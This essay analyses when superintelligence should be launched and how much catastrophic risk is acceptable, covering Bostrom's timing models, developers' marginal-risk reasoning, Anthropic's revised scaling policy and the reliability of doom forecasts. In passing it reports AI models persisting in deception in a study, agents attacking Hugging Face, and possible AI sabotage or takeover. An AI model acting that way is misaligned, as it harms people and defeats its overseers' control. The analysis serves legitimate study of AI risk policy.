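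The calculation leaves out some possible dangers of hurrying. It assumes that reaching AGI five years sooner means losing five years of safety research, but does not otherwise make the system more dangerous. In practice, a rush might also lead developers to choose less safe designs, or leave them with rivals so close behind that they are afraid to pause. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. In many of his scenarios, the best pause is longer than that.

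Safety tests can delay a launch or bring it forward. In one model, the risk when AGI arrives is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and developers run a test each time research has cut that risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk would fail the test 30% of the time. Developers who launch after a run of passes and wait after failures do better than those who fix a date in advance. In the scenario with AGI available today, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by two years but slightly raises the risk.

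Medical progress from other sources would strengthen the case for waiting, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which the death rate falls to 0.07% as soon as AGI is available. With a starting risk of 80%, the best pause in the scenario above then lengthens from 6.3 to 18 years. He thinks a large, quick fall in mortality is unlikely, because new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread around the world. But he gives no probability that a large fall will come before superintelligence, and his argument depends heavily on that probability, just as a patient who might soon get a safe drug has less reason to risk an operation.

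Bostrom does not present the models as a policy. He warns that a pause could go wrong in practice by coming too early, pushing the work into secret or military projects, or turning into a permanent ban. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### The death rate in the model

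All of these delays depend on the assumed death rate during the wait. In an appendix to the paper, Bostrom uses a constant rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. But he introduces his argument with a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is only about 0.75% a year in a world of a little over eight billion people. The model therefore starts with a death rate more than three times as high as that figure implies.

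A worked example, which is not in Bostrom's paper, shows how much this matters. Suppose the risk *P* is 20% now and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait lowers it to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, which is 2.5% more than before. In general, the proportional gain from waiting one more year is

0.1 × *P*/(1 − *P*)

Life after a successful launch is so long that the few years before it hardly count. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the share of people who die during the year. At a death rate of 2.5%, the gain and the loss are equal from the start, so there is no reason to wait. Bostrom's full formula gives a wait of 8.1 months, because it lets the risk fall continuously and gives some weight to the years before the launch. At a death rate of 0.75%, it is worth waiting ten years, until *P* has fallen to 7%. The full formula gives 11.4 years.

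The lower rate is not quite right either, because it is the death rate of the world population, which births keep young. Bostrom's argument concerns a fixed group of people who all grow older, so their death rate would start near 0.75% and then climb. If it rose by about 3.8% a year, they would have the same average of 40 years left, and the best delay would be about seven and a half years.

| Yearly death rate | Best delay | Risk at launch |
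|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | None | 20% |
| 0.75%, constant | 10 years | 7% |
| 0.75%, rising by 3.8% a year | 7.5 years | 9% |

On the rising schedule, the death rate would take about 32 years to reach 2.5%. The constant rate therefore overstates deaths in the first three decades, when most of Bostrom's launch dates fall. In his model, 22% of people now alive die within ten years, compared with about 9% on the rising schedule.

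A more realistic death rate also weakens the case for hurrying towards AGI, but does not always reverse it. In the example with AGI five years away, about 4% of people would die during those years instead of 12%. This is still more than the 2.6% improvement in the chance of success from research that cuts the risk by 5% a year. If the research cut the risk by 10% a year, the improvement would be nearly 5%, and waiting would save more lives than would be lost during the delay.

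Bostrom's conclusions are still far from Russell's. Even with the corrected death rate, the best time to launch in the example is when the risk is still 9%, about the level that Evan Hubinger's post made famous. But the correction does undermine the more hurried advice, because someone who trusts the method and thinks the risk is 20% today would have reason to support a delay of several years rather than months.

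### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% risk of dying in the coming year loses almost nothing by waiting for the launch risk to fall from 20% to 18%. A patient with a 10% risk of dying that year would lose four times as much as they gained from the same wait. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and may not survive a delay. A society that gave extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner than one that weighed everyone's interests equally.

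This argument would fail if living much beyond 70 were worth little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, while old people would have had a full life and could gain little from success. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and rejects it. He thinks people find it appealing because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

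A grandmother might gain from an early launch but want a later one for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom answers that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so such wishes roughly cancel out.

### Objections to the person-affecting calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models leave out most of what people want. He suggests asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that hardly anyone would answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, and that most would find the question absurd. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that these people misunderstand their own interests, and he cannot support such paternalism when it could lead to everyone's death.

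Bostrom reports no survey, so the answers he expects are a guess. His allowance for diminishing returns is based on studies of how people value extra years, but those studies concerned ordinary lifespans, and he extends their results to 1,400 years. Nobody has shown that people who prefer 20 years to 10 would view 1,400 the same way.

Häggström, like many other people alive today, also cares about later generations. A calculation that covers only existing people can still include their wishes for the future, but Bostrom counts only their concern for other living people. Häggström finds this especially odd from a philosopher whose earlier work helped make the far future a central moral concern. Bostrom says he is leaving the impersonal view for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever someone objected. His further complaint,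 that the paper never mentions consent, is about who may decide.

Bostrom replied to readers who raised similar points in an online discussion of the paper. He agreed that people want the world not to end, and said that this preference belonged in the impersonal analysis he had put off. He would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. But he thought it might be one part of a more complex view, and that it was useful to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now.

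That last point supports giving later generations less weight, but not ignoring them. Even modest concern for them makes the wait considerably longer. In the example where the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with Bostrom's own death rate, a person willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for people not yet born would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%.

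Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the launch-or-never model, killing 97% of people so that the other 3% live 1,400 years therefore scores the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Both average 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 years people have now. Hardly anyone would accept the killings, but the reader argued that a person who cares at all about the future of humanity should think the gamble even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors.

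Bostrom replied that his first model shows only that, under its stated assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, and that he never meant to show that such a risk was acceptable. His later models add considerations that the first one ignores. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

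The reader answered that the same comparison works for the later models with a smaller number. In the running example, the best launch in the basic timing model has the same expected value as killing nearly one person in five. Adrian Kent made a similar conversion by asking whether a government would start a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing progress is common in ethics, but it doesn't fit a launch well, because whoever switches on the system is doing something to everyone else. It also relies on a principle that is not in his models. If such principles can forbid the killings whatever the gain in life expectancy, they might also forbid a risky launch.

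Several readers complained that the paper does not put its most important assumptions first. One argued that the result depends largely on the choice of ethical view, yet the paper calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding "if only existing people count". Bostrom pointed to his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and asked how he could have been more upfront. The reader replied that existing people also care about the future, so the subtitle does not make clear that the paper leaves this concern out.

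The paper states its restriction in the subtitle, abstract and conclusion. Its tables show how the best date changes with the discount rate, the quality of life, the speed of safety research and the death rate, but Bostrom never varies the weight given to people who do not yet exist.

The surgery comparison also has limits. A surgeon can usually quote the survival rate from earlier operations, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. When an operation fails, one patient dies and the surgeon can do better with the next, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk at once, including healthy children who could safely have waited decades.

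## The developers' case: risk judged against what rivals would do

Bostrom's models treat the launch of superintelligence as a single decision by humanity. In practice, several companies are trying to build it separately, and each expects the others to continue whatever it does. A developer can therefore argue that the danger exists whether or not it takes part, so it should ask only whether taking part increases or reduces the danger. It can make this argument without setting a limit on the probability of catastrophe, and the leading companies have not set one.

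### Thresholds for ability, words for risk

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could mitigate it. They could define these thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk or by other factors, Koessler and colleagues report. Most chose capability thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that this was still the usual practice.

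The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July has four such thresholds. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI that people rely on so heavily that it could commit serious sabotage. The last covers AI that automates research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

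Anthropic thus gives figures for ability but not for risk. At the sabotage threshold, it recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its systems will not lead to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic doesn't define "substantially", so the wording leaves open whether it would accept an increase of one percentage point.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar methods. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions.

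Companies can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate its risk, but an ability shows only that harm is possible. The likelihood of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that ignores likelihood may set its thresholds too strictly. It could also set them too loosely, if more people were willing to misuse the model than the company assumed.

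Companies do judge the remaining risk, but usually in words rather than numbers. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, as "very low but not negligible". "Very low" could mean one in 1,000 or one in 100 million, a 100,000-fold difference. Such a rating also covers only present models, not the later ones that worry Hubinger.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering both the separate dangers and the overall risk. Anthropic (2026) said these reports "quantify risk", although its policy doesn't require a probability. Many companies judge each danger separately and never combine them. Five independent dangers of 1% each give a 4.9% chance that at least one occurs, so a company could accept each one and still run a total risk it would have rejected.

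### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that an action adds to a chosen baseline. It is a sensible measure for dangers that already exist. Criminals attacked computer systems before they had AI, so a regulator would want to know how many more attacks a new model makes possible. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks kills far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

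A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline, and companies choose different ones. Ziosi and colleagues list comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% without AI, 2% with a company's last model, 3% with the models its rivals already sell and 3.2% once it releases its new model. The company could honestly report the new model's marginal risk as 2.2, 1.2 or 0.2 percentage points, depending on which baseline it used.

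Comparisons with rivals also allow total risk to rise gradually. If each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, 25 releases could make the risk nearly 11 times as high without anybody breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. A similar principle for European railways and other transport systems requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. That works when the existing systems are safe, but nobody has shown that today's AI models are a safe starting point for superintelligence.

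The baseline matters even more for extinction. If nobody built superintelligence, there would be no chance of it killing everyone, so against that baseline a developer's marginal risk is the whole risk. The marginal risk is small only if the baseline includes what rivals would build anyway. If ten equally careful companies were racing to build superintelligence, with a 10% risk of extinction whichever finished first, the risk would still be 10% if any one of them left. Each could truthfully put its own marginal risk at zero, so none of the 10% would be attributed to any company.

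Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if risk estimates accounted for competitors' expected systems, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### How Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic had a safety policy that did not depend on what its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarised it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels", though Anthropic had not stated what probability would be acceptable. The original 2023 policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models' growth outran its ability to follow its safety procedures.

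Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy on 24 February. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

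The company did not weaken its existing safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, the research centre where Koessler and her co-authors worked. The company also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's initial reaction was nevertheless "rather negative".

Anthropic still promises to delay under certain conditions. It must have built, or be about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The promise therefore covers the case in which waiting would least weaken its competitive position. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause at other times.

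If Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must now compare itself with its competitors and describe both the benefits of continuing and its efforts to warn the public. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve. The company has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. Readers of a Risk Report could therefore learn that Anthropic considered the total risk high and was continuing anyway.

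The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has replaced firm barriers with arguments that it judges reasonable itself. He still thinks openly withdrawing a commitment is better than quietly breaking it. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on other companies from the start, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. Rivals had less reason to match the original promise once they learned that Anthropic would drop it if they didn't.

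OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed for the same reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its measures might depend on others adopting similar ones.

### The case against stopping alone

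The best version of the developers' argument is that a careful company reduces the total risk by staying in the field. It doesn't rely on the excuse that somebody else would build advanced AI anyway. A careful company might finish first and build a safer system than its rival would have. It can study the most capable models, which safety researchers most need to understand, and use them to defend against carelessly built AI. It also has more influence on other companies and on lawmakers than it would if it left.

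Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this influence a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the system.

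Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that such a company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's main objection, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is to this second effect. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic draws others into both the race to build it and the race on safety. He considers even Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

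### Two companies that each believe they are the safer one

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the winner's system determines whether humanity survives. Each puts the risk of extinction at 10% from its own system and 15% from its rival's. Alder sees the overall chance of extinction as follows.

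| | Birch carries on | Birch stops |
|---|---|---|
| Alder carries on | 12.5% | 10% |
| Alder stops | 15% | 0% |

If Birch carries on, Alder can cut the risk from 15% to 12.5% by staying in the race. That would save 200 million lives on average, so Alder has a strong reason to stay. Birch's table is the same with the names exchanged, so both companies carry on, each believing that it makes the world safer. Yet each company estimates that the risk would be at least 10% even if it were certain to win the race itself.

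The outcome changes if they can stop together. If Birch stops, Alder would also rather stop, because 0% is better than 10%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does, so the obstacle is a lack of trust.

The two companies may not need much trust. Let *s* be the probability Alder gives to Birch stopping, whatever Alder itself does. Alder should stop if

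(1 − *s*) × 15% < *s* × 10% + (1 − *s*) × 12.5%

which is true whenever *s* is above 20%. On these figures, a company that saw even a one-in-four chance of its rival stopping would reduce the expected risk by stopping first.

The model includes only the risk of extinction. If Alder also wanted the profits, or believed that superintelligence would save enough lives to justify a 10% risk, it might continue after Birch had stopped. The companies would then need an enforceable agreement. Even that might not reduce the risk if there were a third developer. Suppose Cedar is too far behind to win unless both Alder and Birch stop, and its system would carry a 20% risk. If Alder and Birch both stopped, the total risk would fall only if Cedar had less than a 62.5% chance of finishing. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states has this form, so its strength depends on how likely those states are to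 succeed and how dangerous their systems would be.

The case for carrying on is also easily distorted when developers overrate their own safety. Alder believes it is safer than Birch, Birch believes the opposite, and they cannot both be right. If an independent assessor put the risk from each system at 15%, the risk would be the same whether Alder stayed or left. Alder's entire reason for staying would have come from a bias of five percentage points in its own favour.

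Competition may also increase the danger from both systems, for example by shortening safety tests. If Alder has a probability *w* of winning, and its presence adds *d* percentage points to the risk from whichever system comes first, staying reduces the total risk only if

*w* × (Birch's risk − Alder's risk) > *d*

With an even chance of winning, *d* must be below 2.5 points if the gap is five points, and below half a point if the gap is one point. Amodei expects a careful company's influence to make *d* negative. For instance, if Alder's example persuaded Birch to reduce its risk from 15% to 13%, the total would fall to 11.5%. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration outweighs such gains. Stories about job candidates are some evidence of influence, but they can't show whether *d* is positive or negative because they leave out how much faster the rivals are moving.

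### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had become more worried because AI was starting to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

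He proposes three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
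3. Democratic governments seek coordination with China, while the United States keeps its restrictions on chip exports.

In the example of Alder and Birch, the evaluators would raise *s*, because each company could see whether the other was keeping its word. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, according to Financial Express's *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). The second step is harder, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

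Still, in the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was not possible. So he accepts that some level of danger would justify stopping alone, but he doesn't give it as a probability. For legislation, he proposes the principles of risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing.

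Anthropic also slowed down on its own that month. It paused the general release of new frontier models and moved its next training run from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. After training each new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on later ones. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the training delay, and reports that the company would extend the delay if dissatisfied with its progress by January.

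A company can therefore stop some of its work alone without leaving the field to others, at least for a few weeks. The developers' argument is much stronger against a long pause. The pause that often comes out best in Bostrom's models lasts 1.3 years, which is more than ten times the additional six weeks and longer than the lead he thinks any developer has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to produce a policy on the speed of development by that date.

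### Probability limits that inform the thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. To do so, a company has to trace the steps by which a model could contribute to a given harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack and each has a one in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The total risk is about 0.01% a year. If a company allows its model to add another 0.01 percentage points, the model may at most double each group's chance of success. The company can look for signs of a doubling by comparing how well people do on related harmless tasks with and without the model. If safeguards stopped nine of the ten groups from using the model, it could multiply the remaining group's chance by 11 before the added risk reached the limit. The calculation ties the model's ability and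 the strength of its safeguards to a limit on risk, which a company doesn't do when it just picks a worrying ability and attaches precautions to it.

They think the limit should inform these decisions but not determine them. There are few past incidents to base an estimate on, and a strict rule would reward a company for producing a low one. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that no one person can easily steer the final figure. A company that exceeded the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

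A limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. But if the limit only informs decisions, the company can still override it. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company may keep a capability threshold it finds too loose, because the benefits are large or it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. That flexibility is reasonable for moderate harms but gives little protection against extinction. There, the expected benefits are largest and the estimates are least reliable, so a company would nearly always have a reason to override the limit.

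### What the EU requires, and the missing number

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice published in 2025 gives them one way to show they comply. Developers that sign the code must set criteria for accepting each serious risk and apply them before going ahead. They define risk levels mainly by what a model can do, and may add probability estimates.

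The code also requires a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin must allow for a model becoming more capable after its assessment, for tests that fail to reveal its full abilities, and for safeguards that people get around. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the risk, hold back the model, or withdraw it from the market. The developer must also report its reasons for releasing a model. These rules are stricter than current practice because company frameworks often lack a safety margin.

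Even so, the code sets no maximum probability. A developer chooses its own criteria and may express its estimate as a numerical range or as a word such as "moderate". California's law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't cap the probability of one either.

Among companies, xAI came closest to setting a numerical limit on risk. Its August 2025 risk framework required its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. These limits apply to test behaviour, and nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of catastrophe. The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks described here do not set a limit on that probability either.

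Koessler and colleagues think governments should eventually set such a limit for AI, as aviation regulators do for aircraft, because governments are the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society will accept. A common limit would also solve much of Alder and Birch's problem, because if a regulator could stop both, neither would have to trust the other to stop.

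## The case that the probabilities are too weak to set a limit

A regulator who capped the probability of catastrophe would need to know at least roughly how high it was. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, argue that nobody knows this. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they call the estimates "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

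They object to a government using such numbers to restrict what people may do, but not to forecasting in general or to companies using the numbers for their own decisions. They argue that a government owes its citizens reasons, especially when a policy is costly and some people bear more of the cost than others, and that a bare percentage is not a reason.

### Past cases, theory and track records

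Forecasters can justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

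Sceptics who use history to reassure people have the same difficulty. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists earlier predictions that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or global warming would destroy civilisation, though it grants that each has its own reasoning to evaluate. Four failed predictions are weak evidence about a fifth. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, there would still be about a 66% chance that all four failed.

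Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls with size. They can then use physics to calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, considers doing the same with deaths caused by AI. There have been too few deaths to show a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems instead of the future ones that people fear. The same problems limit what we can learn from the AI forecasters that Harford describes, who predict small losses as well as large ones partly because people can check the small ones.

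A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory can only offer a judgement and point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone who is good at predicting elections may have no skill at predicting extinction. They also argue that you cannot tell from a record whether someone exaggerates the probability of rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and a second does too, except that they report 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different events, with probabilities anywhere between 0 and 100%, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the higher score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

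These numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the common events hides the small difference on the rare ones. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability under 1%, somewhat more than a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. A track record could therefore show that a forecaster regularly exaggerates rare events, but it still couldn't show that a forecaster's skill extends to superintelligence.

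Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. They argue, plausibly, that people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and that people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also say that a widely used scoring rule pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. But as they explain in a footnote, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range. That average is the right number to use for a single irreversible decision, even if a few high values pull it up.

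### How far apart the forecasters are

The most elaborate attempt to get good estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The organisers paid people for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds.

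In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at CSET, uses slightly different figures for the same groups, 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

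Lohn (2026) summarises their reasons in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*. The worried group was swayed by cases of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually come slowly. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted. New facts about AI may not settle the disagreement quickly, because the two sides differ on what counts as good evidence.

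The range was no narrower in 2026. The AI forecasters that Harford cites put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, far below the more than 50% that Nate Soares gave for AI alone within a decade. People on both sides distrust the combined forecasts. In *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a writer who puts the risk from AI at 50% by 2100 calls them all suspect and notes that some differ more than tenfold. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that predictions vary so much "because we are clueless".

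Being clueless about a risk is different from knowing that it is low. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. But you have evidence of a star on only one side in six, and as many as four of the six could have one. Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an outcome Belief, here one in six, and what remains after subtracting the evidence against it Plausibility, here four in six. The gap between the two is ignorance, which a single percentage does not show.

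He shows that the two groups in the 2023 study could agree about the evidence for catastrophe. In an invented example, both groups have a Belief of 0.05%. The sceptics have 49.95% against catastrophe and are ignorant about the remaining 50%, while the worried group has 0.15% against it and is ignorant about 99.8%. Dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against it gives 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the worried group. Even the sceptics would find catastrophe about 50% plausible.

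Lohn admits that his two measures also try to quantify the unknowable and that different ways of combining experts' answers can give strange results. But he adds that a high Plausibility might justify stronger action, while most critics of p(doom) draw a different conclusion from our ignorance of the risk.

### Testable claims and proportionate evidence

Heidy Khlaaf is chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to World Journal's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, a Chinese-language article from September 2026, she says that people have not given even one concrete example of how a superintelligence would lead to doom. She considers claims of doom unscientific because nobody can prove them true or false.

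A forecast of a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years is hard to refute. Survival would be consistent with it, and after extinction nobody would be left to check. Jensen Huang's view that there is virtually no chance of extinction by 2030 is hard to refute for the same reason. Nobody can test by waiting whether a reactor has a one in two million chance a year of a large radioactive release, either, but engineers can test the parts from which they calculated that number.

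Khlaaf's demand is therefore too strict for the whole forecast, but it exposes a real weakness when applied to the parts. Researchers have begun to test some of these parts. Lohn mentions a study in which models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time, but this doesn't show when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that covered smaller harms from AI and losses from cybercrime, as well as a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. We will learn the answers to the smaller questions first. Narayanan advises the panel behind this survey and thinks it extremely valuable.

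*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 essay from Homeland Security Newswire, argues that warnings about AI need evidence in proportion to their claims. It asks people who warn about AI to be as disciplined as the Manhattan Project physicists who checked whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the air, by examining separately what a system can do, how likely it is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. Its main target is Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

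This is good advice, but the example also supports the other side. The physicists needed evidence that the bomb would not ignite the air before they could responsibly test it. Edward Teller, who raised the worry, did not have to prove it right. If AI developers followed that precedent, they would have to produce evidence of safety themselves before building a superintelligence.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which is known for its research on nuclear strategy, has tried to supply the concrete scenarios that Khlaaf finds missing. His team of three started from the hypothesis that no scenario could conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

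In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer explains that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but firing all of them could not irradiate all usable farmland or raise as much ash as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Disease is more dangerous, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for humanity to recover. To leave only 8,000, it would have to kill 99.9999%. Still, his team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone, so it could not rule out extinction.

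This kind of work is more useful to a regulator than another percentage, because it identifies what to protect. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental doom also recommend tracing each path to disaster, and they expect most of the remedies to be familiar. But Vermeer considered only methods that people already understand, and a superintelligence might find others. His argument also offers little reassurance about disasters short of extinction, since a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave nearly eight billion dead even though the species survived.

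### When a tiny chance outweighs everything

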